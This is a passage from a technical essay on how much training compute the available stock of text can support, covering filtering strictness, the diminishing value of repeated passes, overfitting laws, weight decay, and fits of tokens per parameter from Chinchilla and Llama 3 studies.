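| 40 percent | 204 trillion | 1,020 trillion | 3.1e29 |

With the strict filter, the ceiling falls to between 5e26 and 1e27 FLOP. That is about the estimated size of Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra, the largest runs so far. Either developers have already reached the ceiling, or they use more text than this filter would let through. The second seems more likely. In Epoch AI's list of training datasets, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 2025 model, has 36 trillion tokens, three to four times the 8 to 12 trillion unique tokens in the table's first two rows. (Some of those 36 trillion may be repeats or machine-written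 text.)

The strict share is also too low for a worldwide stock because it counts only English text. In Mohri and colleagues' sample, only 28.2 percent of the tokens passed the English filter, so DCLM-Baseline's 2.1 percent of the whole sample is about 7.4 percent of the English text. If developers filtered every other language equally strictly, 510 trillion raw tokens would yield 38 trillion unique ones, and the ceiling with fivefold credit would be about 1.1e28. Leaving out other languages therefore accounts for about a factor of ten in the apparent drop in the ceiling from strict filtering.

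A more basic problem is that the contest rewards strict filtering. Li and colleagues compared three cut-offs for their classifier with a model of 6.9 billion parameters. Keeping the top 10 percent of documents gave a score of 41.0 on 22 tasks, compared with 39.8 for the top 15 percent and 38.7 for the top 20 percent. But that model needed only 138 billion training tokens, and the pool for its size class held 7.85 trillion, or 57 times as many. The ratio is the same in every size class of the contest. Filters that worked well at small sizes also worked well at larger ones, but the contest tested this only where text was plentiful. A developer training at the ceiling would need all the usable text, and could not discard good documents in favour of slightly better ones.

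### Looser filters for larger runs

The best filter should therefore depend on the size of the run. Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed this first for models that match images with captions. They started with a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and trained models on budgets of 32 million to 640 million examples, counting repeats. A strict filter leaves few examples, so a larger budget means repeating each one more often. With 12.8 million examples and a budget of 128 million, the model sees each one ten times. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the filter should become less strict as compute grows.

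Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case for text, no filter at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Li and colleagues' pool and made five filtered versions, from a loose one that kept about half the text to DCLM-Baseline. They trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered sample and on each filtered version for different lengths of time, repeating the text where necessary. They scored the models by their average loss on three other collections of text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results with little compute, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it overtook all five filtered versions after enough training.

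Bad text did little harm to large models. Adding documents with their words in random order made a model with 15 million parameters worse, but one with 330 million eventually did better with them than without them in most of the mixtures. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, which may be why the model can learn something from it.

The compute needed for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text rises steeply with the size of the pool. For a model with 1 billion parameters, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb-style filtering after about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. Extrapolating to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimated that this would happen at around 1e30 FLOP. They got similar figures whether they fixed the number of tokens per parameter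 at 600 or the number of passes at four. But that pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest they tested, and all of their models were dense.

Taken at face value, this result doesn't justify a usable share of 100 percent in the ceiling calculation. The crossover at 1e30 FLOP is 20 times the published ceiling, and the runs behind it are far from compute-optimal. At 1e30 FLOP, four passes over 240 trillion tokens would take a model of about 170 trillion parameters, or five to six tokens per parameter. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would mean about 40 passes over the pool. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

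Jha and colleagues think that a filter of intermediate strictness, with fewer repeats, would probably work better than either strict filtering or none. They trained small models, with 80 million active parameters, on a fixed budget of about 1.6 billion tokens. When the number of repeats was equal, a larger share of filtered text always gave a lower loss. But the DCLM filter shrinks its pool more than fortyfold, so it is fairer to compare strictly filtered text used 32 times with unfiltered text used once. In that comparison, the unfiltered text gave a lower loss.

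This supports a share of 10 to 40 percent for a run near the ceiling, perhaps in the upper half of that range. The formula implies that loosening the filter to keep 40 percent of the text instead of 20 would quadruple the ceiling, but it counts every token as equally useful. The second 20 percent is text that the stricter filter rejected, so it may be less useful. If those tokens taught the model half as much as the others, the effective stock would grow by 50 percent and the ceiling would rise by a factor of 2.25.

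## How much does repeating the text raise the ceiling?

About 100 trillion unique tokens remain after filtering. Training on each of them once would support a compute-optimal run of 3e27 FLOP. The published ceiling of 5e28 is about 16 times higher because Villalobos and colleagues assumed that repeated passes increase the effective amount of data by 3 to 5 times.

Under the formula C = 6D²/k, a threefold gain in effective tokens raises the ceiling by a factor of 9, and a fivefold gain raises it by a factor of 25. Experiments on small models provide good evidence for a threefold gain. A fivefold gain is less certain, because two studies from 2026 found that repetition carries a larger penalty than earlier work suggested, and that too much of it makes a model worse.

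### How repeated text loses value

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, worked out the law behind this gain. They assumed that on each pass a model learns a fixed share of what is still new to it in the text. Each pass is then worth a fixed fraction of the pass before, so the values of the passes form a geometric series. They approximated its sum with an exponential:

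D = U × [1 + s × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/s))]

Here D is the number of effective tokens, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes. The constant s sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. With one pass, D equals U. With a few passes, D is almost R × U, so repeated text is nearly as good as fresh text. With very many passes, the exponential term approaches zero and D approaches its upper limit of (1 + s) × U.

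Fitting the law to the experiments gave s = 15.4. With that value, the second pass adds 97 percent as much as the first, the fifth adds 80 percent, the sixteenth 39 percent and the thirty-eighth 9 percent. Repetition can never make the text worth more than 16.4 times its unique tokens.

The experiments covered more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, trained on parts of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. In some experiments, Muennighoff and colleagues kept the number of processed tokens fixed and reduced the amount of unique text. The largest model in this group, with 8.7 billion parameters, had a loss only 0.5 percent higher when it trained four times on 44 billion tokens than when it trained once on 178 billion. Models with 4.2 billion parameters scored about as well on 19 language tasks after four passes as after one, but worse when they repeated a smaller text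 more often.

Another experiment held the amount of unique text fixed while increasing both model size and the number of passes. For 100 million unique tokens, the best model for a single pass has about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss, less than half that of the single-pass model, came with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and 20 to 60 passes. Heavy repetition can therefore help a developer who has little text and doesn't mind using compute inefficiently.

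The law is less reliable for heavy repetition than for four passes. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted it to 182 runs and left out runs in which extra passes or parameters made the model worse, because the formula can't represent a loss that rises. When they trained models for 44 passes, the loss rose partway through training and ended well above the prediction.

### The gain of 3 to 15, and the cap at 5

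According to Villalobos and colleagues, the 2023 experiments put the largest possible gain from repetition between 3 and 15 times. With s = 15.4, however, the law has a single maximum of 16.4. The range probably comes from two versions of the fit, whose values of s, 2.9 and 15.4, round to 3 and 15. The main version, with s = 15.4, discounts both repeated text and excess parameters, meaning those beyond the best number for one pass over the unique text. Muennighoff and colleagues also fitted a version that discounts only repeated text, which explained 74 percent of the variation in loss, compared with 78 percent for the main one.

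The lower value, s = 2.9, would reduce the ceiling a good deal. A gain of 3 would take 4.4 passes instead of 3.1, and the gain could never exceed 3.9.

Villalobos and colleagues kept 3 as the lower end of their range but cut the upper end from 15 to 5. They reasoned that a gain of 15 would take a very inefficient run, with far more passes than developers normally use. The law bears this out. Solving it for the number of passes that gives a gain of g (effective tokens divided by unique tokens) yields

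R = 1 − s × ln(1 − (g − 1)/s)

With s = 15.4, a gain of 3 takes 3.1 passes, a gain of 5 takes 5.6, and a gain of 15 takes 38.

The cap at 5 also remains reasonable when the constant s changes. Lovelace and colleagues refitted the same exponential law and got s = 7.8 on their own experiments and s = 23.8 on those of Muennighoff and colleagues. A gain of 5 takes 6.6 passes with the lower value and 5.4 with the higher. The maximum gain changes much more, from 8.8 to 24.8. A gain of 5 is impossible only in the version with s = 2.9.

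### Effective tokens understate the compute

The published ceiling counts effective tokens, so it leaves out part of the compute spent on repeated passes. The decay law gives the size of the omitted compute. The next table assumes 100 trillion unique tokens and a model with one parameter for every 20 effective tokens.

| Gain | Passes | Processed tokens | Parameters | Ceiling from effective tokens (FLOP) | Compute spent (FLOP) |
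|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 trillion | 5 trillion | 3e27 | 3e27 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 314 trillion | 15 trillion | 2.7e28 | 2.8e28 |
| 5 | 5.6 | 563 trillion | 25 trillion | 7.5e28 | 8.4e28 |
| 15 | 38 | 3,800 trillion | 75 trillion | 6.8e29 | 1.7e30 |

The published ceiling of 4.8e28 implies a gain of about 4, which takes 4.3 passes. Counting processed tokens instead of effective tokens would raise the ceiling by 8 percent to 5.2e28, a small change next to the uncertainty about the stock of text. At a gain of 5, the run uses 13 percent more compute than the ceiling calculated from effective tokens, and at a gain of 15 it uses 2.5 times as much. Going from a gain of 5 to 15 triples the effective tokens but takes 20 times the compute, whereas tripling the tokens with fresh text would take 9 times.

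The table also leaves out the discount on excess parameters. In the main version of the law, extra parameters lose value in the same way as extra passes, but faster, with a constant of 5.3 instead of 15.4. The best model for one pass over 100 trillion tokens has 5 trillion parameters. With the discount, a model with 25 trillion would perform like one with 19 trillion, so the run in the third row would do somewhat worse than a run on 500 trillion fresh tokens.

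That discount on parameters may not be real. Lovelace and colleagues traced it to the constants of the underlying loss law, which Muennighoff and colleagues had fitted to data points from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. With those constants, the law explains only 71 percent of the variation among the runs that didn't repeat text. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the constants directly to these runs, the law explained 99 percent and the discount disappeared.

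Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could make up as much as half of the training data without lowering scores on language tasks. Doubling a dataset with code and then training on it four times would give eight times as many useful tokens. This doesn't raise the ceiling much, since Educating Silicon estimates that there are only 0.8 trillion tokens of public code.

### When repetition makes a model worse

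A model overfits when it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. The exponential law does not account for overfitting, because the number of effective tokens can only grow with more passes. Lovelace and colleagues proposed a law that includes this effect.

They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 passes. The models that repeated text had 25 to 500 million parameters. They fitted the ordinary loss law to the single-pass runs, then used it to predict the loss of every other run as if all its processed tokens were fresh. The gap between the actual and the predicted loss is the extra loss due to repetition.

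This cost was higher for larger models and for smaller amounts of unique text. In its simplest form, their law is

L = E + A/N^a + B/(RU)^b + P × (R − 1) × N/U

In the third term, repeated tokens count as if they were fresh. The fourth term is a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the number of extra passes and with the number of parameters per unique token. P is a constant fitted to the runs. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, so the same number of passes can help a small model but harm a large one.

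With this one extra constant, the law explained 95 percent of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58 percent for the exponential law. A version with four constants explained 99 percent. In that version, each extra pass adds more to the penalty than the one before. For a model with 250 million parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens, the predicted penalty is about 0.135. By comparison, training a model four times too large with Chinchilla's compute raises the predicted loss by only about 0.02.

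The penalty also improved the fit on the runs that Muennighoff and colleagues had published, which made up to 64 passes over the text. Among the runs that repeated text, the one-constant law explained 94 percent of the variation, while the exponential law explained 84 percent. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their own experiments on FineWeb-Edu, a more strictly filtered collection, P changed by only 5 percent.

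Lovelace and colleagues then tested the laws by training the model that each one predicts will be best. For 500 million unique tokens and 2e19 FLOP, they compared three such models by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss law, repeated tokens count as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
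| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the laws had to predict which untried run would work best. The law with the penalty also gave the best model in two similar tests with less compute.

### The compute that a fixed text can absorb

If repetition can raise the loss, a fixed text may have a compute budget beyond which more compute stops helping. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, looked for this point. They trained 175 models with 23 to 361 million parameters on web text, for 1 to 16 passes and with 5 to 300 processed tokens per parameter. For each model size, they also measured how the loss falls with more fresh text, and used that curve to find how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss as a repeated run.

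A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of the repeated tokens fell with more passes, reaching half a fresh token after what Chai and Xiong call the critical number of passes. This number was 4.0 to 5.3 for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and 10 to 12 for models trained on 300.

These measurements suggest that a gain of 5 is too high for a compute-optimal run. After 5.3 passes, the 4.3 extra passes are worth half as much as fresh text, so the gain is 1 + 0.5 × 4.3, or about 3.2. The exponential law with s = 15.4 gives 4.8 for the same number of passes. If the critical number is 4.0, the gain after 4.0 passes is 2.5. For 100 trillion unique tokens, gains of 2.5 to 3.2 put the ceiling at 1.9e28 to 3e28 FLOP, compared with 7.5e28 for a gain of 5.

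Chai and Xiong combined the loss law for fresh text with their own formula for the penalty from repetition, then used the result to find the best split between model size and passes over the text at every compute budget. As compute grows, the best model size and number of passes increase at about the same rate, until the loss reaches a minimum.

| Unique tokens (U) | Parameters at the minimum | Passes | Compute (FLOP) | Compute divided by U² |
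|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 164 million | 5.3 | 2.6e18 | 10.4 |
| 1 billion | 297 million | 5.6 | 9.9e18 | 9.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 361 million | 6.1 | 2.0e19 | 8.9 |

Within the range of their experiments, exceeding these compute budgets raises the loss, however the extra compute is spent. The minimum for 1.5 billion tokens is at the largest model they trained, so the true minimum may be at a larger one. The minima are also estimates from fitted curves. In the measured runs near 0.5 and 1.5 billion tokens, the loss was lowest after four passes.

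The last column is nearly constant because a run of R passes over U unique tokens uses 6R²U²/k FLOP, where k is the number of processed tokens per parameter. With about 5.5 passes and 20 tokens per parameter, that is 9U², or roughly 10U². For 100 trillion unique tokens, 10U² is 1e29 FLOP, about twice the published ceiling.

Chai and Xiong don't make this extrapolation. It goes from at most 1.5 billion tokens to 100 trillion, a factor of 67,000, and from 2e19 FLOP to 1e29, a factor of 5 billion. It also depends on the best number of passes staying near 5.5. Since compute grows with the square of that number, three passes would give 2.7e28 FLOP and ten would give 3e29.

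The evidence on how the best number of passes changes with scale is mixed. The best number rises slightly down the table, from 5.3 to 6.1. In another experiment, Chai and Xiong gave models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters the same amount of unique text per parameter. The best number stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 on web text, and fell from 3.1 to 2.5 on code. Their formula suggests that fewer passes would be best at very large scale. The penalty for repetition depends on the number of extra passes and the unique tokens per parameter, so it stays the same when the model and the text grow together. The benefit of further training shrinks as models grow, so at some scale the penalty for a fifth pass would outweigh its benefit.

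The 1e29 figure is close to the 8.4e28 FLOP that a fivefold gain requires under the exponential law, but this is weak confirmation. Both figures describe a run of about 5.5 passes at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, so they have to be similar. The resulting model would match one trained on about 500 trillion fresh tokens under the exponential law, but little more than 300 trillion with the values that Chai and Xiong measured.

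Using one number of passes for the whole stock is also a simplification. Chai and Xiong trained small models separately on seven kinds of text. Every model improved for at least four passes, but after 16 passes the loss on code was well above its minimum, while the loss on books hadn't risen. A developer could therefore repeat books more often than code. The order of repetition matters too, since training on one part of the text several times in a row was much worse than going through the whole text several times.

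### Larger models or more passes?

The two studies from 2026 give different advice to a developer who has reached the critical number of passes and still has compute left. Chai and Xiong found that no split of the extra compute lowers the loss within their range. Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer passes. (Muennighoff and colleagues had advised putting extra compute into passes slightly faster than into parameters. In one test with 25 billion unique tokens, their recommended model did better than a larger one chosen by the ordinary loss law.)

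Most of the disagreement comes from the different ranges of models the studies tested. Chai and Xiong's main experiments stopped at 361 million parameters and didn't go below 5 processed tokens per parameter. The best model in Lovelace and colleagues' test on 500 million tokens had 2.2 billion parameters and only 0.7 processed tokens per parameter. Its budget of 2e19 FLOP was nearly 8 times the compute at which Chai and Xiong's curves reach their minimum for the same amount of text. Doubling the compute to reach that budget still lowered perplexity from 18.5 to 17.7.

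Chai and Xiong found the same pattern in a separate set of runs, which trained models with up to 2 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens. As model size rose from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, the best number of passes fell from 15 to 4, but the lowest loss kept falling. A 252-million-parameter model reached 0.999 bits per byte (a measure of loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer) after eight passes. The 2-billion-parameter model reached 0.964 after four passes, using about 4.8e19 FLOP, almost five times the compute at the fitted minimum for this amount of text. Chai and Xiong note that further gains would have to come from larger models with fewer tokens per parameter.

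So 10U² is the point where compute stops helping for models with a conventional ratio of tokens to parameters. Larger models can use more, although they also seem to reach a limit. Lovelace and colleagues used their law to choose models for several compute budgets, then trained them. With 250 million unique tokens, perplexity rose from 22.9 at 5e18 FLOP to 23.1 at 1e19. With 500 million, it rose from 17.7 at 2e19 to 18.2 at 3e19. Both best results came at 80U², which for 100 trillion tokens would be 8e29 FLOP. That figure is even rougher than 1e29, because only a few runs support it and a different split of the larger budgets might have worked better.

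### Weight decay and ensembling

These limits depend on how the developer trains the model. Regularisation is any change to training that discourages a model from memorising. The most common form is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Chai and Xiong used none, so their models probably overfitted sooner than a developer's would. Lovelace and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1, the usual strength, for the results described so far.

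Lovelace and colleagues also trained models with stronger weight decay. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the overfitting constant P by about 70 percent, from 0.023 to 0.007. At 3.0, P fell to 0.0008. But stronger weight decay also makes a model worse when all the text is fresh. The fitted law's lowest possible loss rose from 1.84 to 2.05 at a strength of 1.0, and to 2.79 at 3.0.

Strong weight decay therefore helps only when compute is plentiful relative to text. Lovelace and colleagues calculated that, with U = 250 million unique tokens, a strength of 1.0 overtakes 0.1 at about 3e18 FLOP, or 50U². The next table shows the perplexity of the best recommended model at three budgets.

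| Compute (FLOP) | Compute divided by U² | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e18 | 48 | 23.4 | 22.9 |
| 5e18 | 80 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| 1e19 | 160 | 23.1 | 20.3 |

With strong weight decay, the loss was still falling at the largest budget. At 1e19 FLOP, the model with strong weight decay had 1 billion parameters and was trained for six passes over the text, while the one with ordinary weight decay had 3 billion and was trained for two. So strong weight decay makes additional passes useful again and moves the point where compute stops helping to somewhere beyond 160U².

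The published ceiling is well below these budgets, at about 5U². Even with a fivefold gain from repetition, a run would use only about 8U². In Lovelace and colleagues' calculations, even a moderate weight decay of 0.5 starts to help only at 17 to 35U². The threshold was lower for larger amounts of text, so it might be lower still for 100 trillion tokens. On present evidence, though, weight decay extends what a developer can do beyond the ceiling more than it raises the ceiling.

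Strong weight decay makes the exponential law more accurate. At a strength of 1.0, the law explained 95 percent of the variation among Lovelace and colleagues' repeated runs, with s = 14.0, close to the original 15.4. At that value, a gain of 5 would take 5.7 passes. Villalobos and colleagues' upper figure is therefore plausible for a heavily regularised model, though such a model starts from a higher loss.

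None of these laws is safe to extrapolate to the ceiling. For a model with 5 trillion parameters and 100 trillion unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues' four-constant law with ordinary weight decay gives a penalty of about 0.04 for a second pass. More text could lower the loss by at most about 0.005 at that scale, so even one repeat would make the model worse. With the constants for strong weight decay, the penalty is about 0.00001 and the second pass helps. The two versions differ so much because their exponents differ slightly and the extrapolation applies them to numbers thousands of times larger than any in the experiments. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their exponents for models as large as those developers now train.

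Developers can also get more out of a fixed text by ensembling, which means training several models independently on the same text and combining their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how low the loss can go when text is limited but compute is not. With the paper's regularised recipe, the loss kept falling towards an estimated limit as models grew larger. Ensembles approached a clearly lower limit. With 200 million unique tokens, the combination of repetition, regularisation, larger models and ensembling reached a loss that the baseline would need 5.17 times as much text to match. The fitted curves imply a similar saving for larger amounts of text.

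If a 5.17-fold saving applied to the whole stock, the formula would raise the ceiling about 27 times. But Kim and colleagues measured that saving in the limit of unlimited parameters and an unlimited number of models in the ensemble. It measures how good a model the text could support, but not how much compute it would take to reach that quality. The stock of 100 trillion tokens is also 500,000 times larger than the 200 million tokens they used.

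## How many tokens should each parameter be trained on?

The compute ceiling is inversely proportional to k, the number of training tokens per parameter, because a higher k means a smaller model for the same text. With D = 400 trillion effective tokens, the formula C = 6D²/k gives a ceiling of 9.6e29/k FLOP. This is 4.8e28 FLOP at the usual value of k = 20 and 9.6e27 FLOP at k = 100.

Nobody has measured k anywhere near this scale. To measure it, researchers have to train models of several sizes with the same compute and see which gets the lowest loss. The studies below did this with budgets up to about 1e22 FLOP, and the proposed ceiling is five million times larger. A single large run isn't enough to measure k, because it doesn't show whether a larger or smaller model would have done better with the same compute. The comparison of Chinchilla with Gopher, at about 6e23 FLOP, covered only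 two sizes.

Over a five-million-fold increase in compute, a slight drift in k, the number of training tokens per parameter, matters more than its value today. Suppose the best number of tokens, D, grows as C^m, where C is training compute. Since the number of parameters, N, is C/(6D), k = D/N = 6D²/C, which grows as C^(2m − 1). With m = 0.5, k stays constant. With m = 0.51, k rises by 36 percent over that increase in compute, and with m = 0.54 it more than triples.

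### Three estimates from the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. The estimates nearly agree for small models, ranging from 19 to 23 tokens per parameter at 400 million parameters. At 10 trillion parameters, which is closer to the ceiling, the estimate is 22 from the training curves of fixed model sizes, 29 from the best sizes at nine fixed budgets, and 143 from the fitted loss law. The corresponding values of m are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54.

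The loss law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute budget, though they trained Chinchilla on 20. They attributed the high figure to a slight bend in their data at large budgets, but Besiroglu and colleagues traced it to a fitting routine that had stopped too early. The refitted constants imply about 20, in line with the other two methods.

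In the refitted law, m is slightly below 0.5, so the number of tokens per parameter, k, falls as compute grows. It reaches about 14 at 400 trillion tokens, which puts the ceiling at 7e28 FLOP. The uncertainty is large because m has a standard error of 0.018. If k is correct at Chinchilla's size, the 80 percent interval for m alone allows k at the ceiling to range from 8, which gives 1.3e29 FLOP, to 23, which gives 4e28 FLOP.

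Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, checked whether mistakes in counting parameters could have distorted the rule. The sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues listed for their 50 models differ by up to 15 percent from the sizes calculated from the models' dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the fit with three versions of the counts. The ratio stayed near 20 in all three, and fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter with each tenfold increase in compute. The ceiling is about five tenfold increases above Chinchilla, so the ratio there would be between 14 and 17. This isn't independent support for the refit, since Schaeffer and colleagues used the same fitting code.

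They also introduced errors on purpose. Multiplying every model's size by the same factor changed the level of k but left it constant as compute grew. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model's size made k change with compute. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model but barely changes the largest, and adding them raised the loss law's size exponent to 0.48. With that exponent, k would rise nearly fivefold between Chinchilla's budget and the ceiling.

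Kaplan and colleagues made an error of this kind when they left out the parameters that encode the vocabulary, which make up a large share of a small model. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a study by Pearce and Song, who found that including them raised the size exponent from 0.135 to 0.366.

### Llama 3 and a rising ratio

The main evidence for a higher ratio comes from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget, and fitted a power law to the results. At 3.8e25 FLOP, the planned budget for Meta's largest model, the fitted optimum was 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter.

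The formula printed in the paper, D = 0.29 × C^0.53, doesn't reproduce this result. It gives only 10.5 trillion tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP. Rounding explains most of the difference. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recovered an exponent of 0.537 from the same data, and with that value the formula gives 15.8 trillion.

It is therefore safer to start from the published point of 16.55 trillion tokens and use only the exponent:

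C = 3.8e25 × (400/16.55)^(1/0.537) = 1.4e28

At that point k is 67. The rounded exponent of 0.53 gives 62 tokens per parameter and a ceiling of 1.5e28. Either way, the ceiling is less than a third of the 4.8e28 that a constant 20 implies. On Meta's law, a run of 4.8e28 FLOP would need 730 to 770 trillion tokens, almost twice the projected stock. (Using both printed constants as they stand would give a ceiling of 3.7e28, which shows how much a rounded exponent can matter at this distance.)

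Most of the rise in k occurs at budgets larger than those Meta tested in its experiments. At the largest tested budget, 1e22 FLOP, the law gives a k of about 25 tokens per parameter, which is close to the usual rule. Llama 3.1 405B doesn't test the higher figure, because it is the only model Meta trained at its budget.

Czech and colleagues doubt even the figure of 41 tokens per parameter. Meta's researchers found the best model size at each budget by fitting a parabola to the losses and taking its lowest point. The true curve isn't quite a parabola, so the fitted lowest point can be slightly off even with perfect data. In a simulation with Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants, the error in the best model size was 4 percent when the tested sizes ran from a sixteenth of the best size to sixteen times it. That error is the same at every budget, so it doesn't make the estimated ratio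 drift as budgets grow. A worse problem arises when the tested sizes aren't centred on the best one, or when the curve is too flat to locate its lowest point.

To measure the combined effect, Czech and colleagues read the data points off Meta's published plot and fitted the loss law to them directly. Compared with this direct fit, the parabolas overestimate the best number of tokens at 3.8e25 FLOP by about 60 percent. Because compute is fixed, they also underestimate the number of parameters by the same factor of 1.6, so k, the ratio of tokens to parameters, is too high by a factor of 1.6 × 1.6, or about 2.6. The corrected ratio is roughly 16. When Czech and colleagues removed the budgets with off-centre sizes or very flat curves, the parabolas gave nearly the same answer as the direct fit.

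The two exponents in their fit are almost equal, so k, the number of tokens per parameter, hardly changes with scale. Extrapolated to 400 trillion tokens, the fit gives a k of about 19 and a ceiling of 5.1e28 FLOP. The same experiments therefore support a ceiling of either 1.4e28 or 5.1e28 FLOP, depending on how one fits them.

This disagreement costs a developer little. Czech and colleagues estimate that using the parabolas' answer wastes 6.5 percent of the compute in a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's, worth about $1.4 million. Meta's researchers also noticed that the curves flatten around the best model size as the compute budget grows, and took this as a sign that small changes in the split between parameters and tokens hardly matter. Changing k affects the ceiling much more than it affects the model's quality.

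### A loss law with an interaction

The correction by Czech and colleagues relies on the usual loss law, which adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of text, so the benefit of more text doesn't depend on model size. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that model size and text interact. In 404 runs from an earlier study, increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

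Their alternative raises the sum of the two terms to a power q:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^q

With q = 1, this is the usual law. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to their own runs of up to 1e21 FLOP, then used them to predict the loss of three models trained with about 1e22 FLOP. The average error was 0.7 percent for the new law and 5.2 percent for the usual one. On the earlier study's runs, the two laws had similar errors at the largest scale, 2.3 and 2.5 percent.

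The best ratio of tokens to parameters has the same formula in both laws, and it stays constant if *a* and *b* are equal. But the fitted constants differ, and Videau and colleagues report that the gap between the two ratios grows to a factor of 100 at the compute of frontier runs. The new law's ratio followed the measured optima more closely. A hundredfold error in k would make the ceiling wrong by the same factor, so a direct fit of the usual law isn't automatically safer than a parabola. The direct fit seems reasonably safe when the fitted exponents are nearly equal, as they were in the Llama 3 data.

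The next table extends each fit to 400 trillion tokens.

| Basis | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant ratio of 20 | 20 | 20 trillion | 4.8e28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, training curves | 22 | 18 trillion | 4.4e28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 30 | 14 trillion | 3.2e28 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, loss law as published | 117 | 3.4 trillion | 8.2e27 |
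| Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted loss law | 14 | 29 trillion | 7.0e28 |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, power law | 62 to 67 | 6.0 to 6.5 trillion | 1.4e28 to 1.5e28 |
| Czech and colleagues, same data | 19 | 21 trillion | 5.1e28 |

Excluding the published loss law, which came from a faulty fit, the ceilings range from 1.4e28 to 7e28, a factor of five. A constant 20 tokens per parameter is a reasonable but rough central value, because the two reanalyses give somewhat lower ratios (14 and 19) and the remaining fits give higher ones.

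### Text, tokenizers and training methods

Some of the spread between studies is real, because the best ratio depends on the text and on how the developer trains the model. If the two exponents in the loss law are equal, the lowest loss comes at

k = (B/A)^(1/a)

B measures how much a shortage of text adds to the loss, and A measures the same for a shortage of parameters. If a developer switches to text in which each token is as useful for training as two were before, k halves, because the model needs fewer tokens and the saved compute is better used on extra parameters. A design that gets twice as much out of each parameter doubles k.

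Measurements agree with the first half of this. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, who found that higher-quality text lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. The kind of text can also affect the drift. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their fixed-budget experiment on other datasets, m was 0.50 for web pages and 0.47 for code, so on code the ratio would fall with scale.

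This effect probably lowers the ceiling somewhat. Most experiments use a small, well-filtered sample, but a run at the ceiling would need all the usable text. If the average token in that larger collection is less informative, the best k for it is higher than the experiments suggest.

The best number of tokens per parameter also depends on the tokenizer. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best ratio of bytes to parameters stays nearly constant across compute budgets and tokenizers, and recommends keeping that ratio when the tokenizer changes. At 4 bytes per token, 20 tokens per parameter is 80 bytes per parameter. A tokenizer that averages 3 bytes per token would split those 80 bytes into about 27 tokens. Switching to it would therefore raise the compute ceiling by 33 percent, rather than the 78 percent that follows from keeping k at 20, because the model would stay the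 same size and train on a third more tokens.

Differences between tokenizers don't seem to explain why Llama 3's ratio is higher than Chinchilla's. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, compared with about 32,000 for Chinchilla, and larger vocabularies usually fit more text into each token. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English text, up from 3.17 for Llama 2's. The gap between Llama 3's 41 tokens per parameter and Chinchilla's 20 is therefore probably even wider when measured in bytes.

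Among training methods, the learning-rate schedule has had the largest known effect on the recommended number of tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues recommended far too little text because of how they set the schedule. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a model turns out clearly worse when its schedule is planned for a run more than 25 percent longer than the actual one.

Muon, a recent optimizer (the rule that turns measured errors into corrections to the parameters), has changed the ratio only slightly. Chai and Xiong trained their models with it and found a best ratio of about 25 tokens per parameter for fresh text. The ratio was between 16 and 24 when they repeated the text, because repeated tokens improve a model less than fresh ones, so more of the compute should go into parameters. Their largest model in these fits had only 361 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence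 about whether the ratio drifts with scale.

### Why developers overtrain

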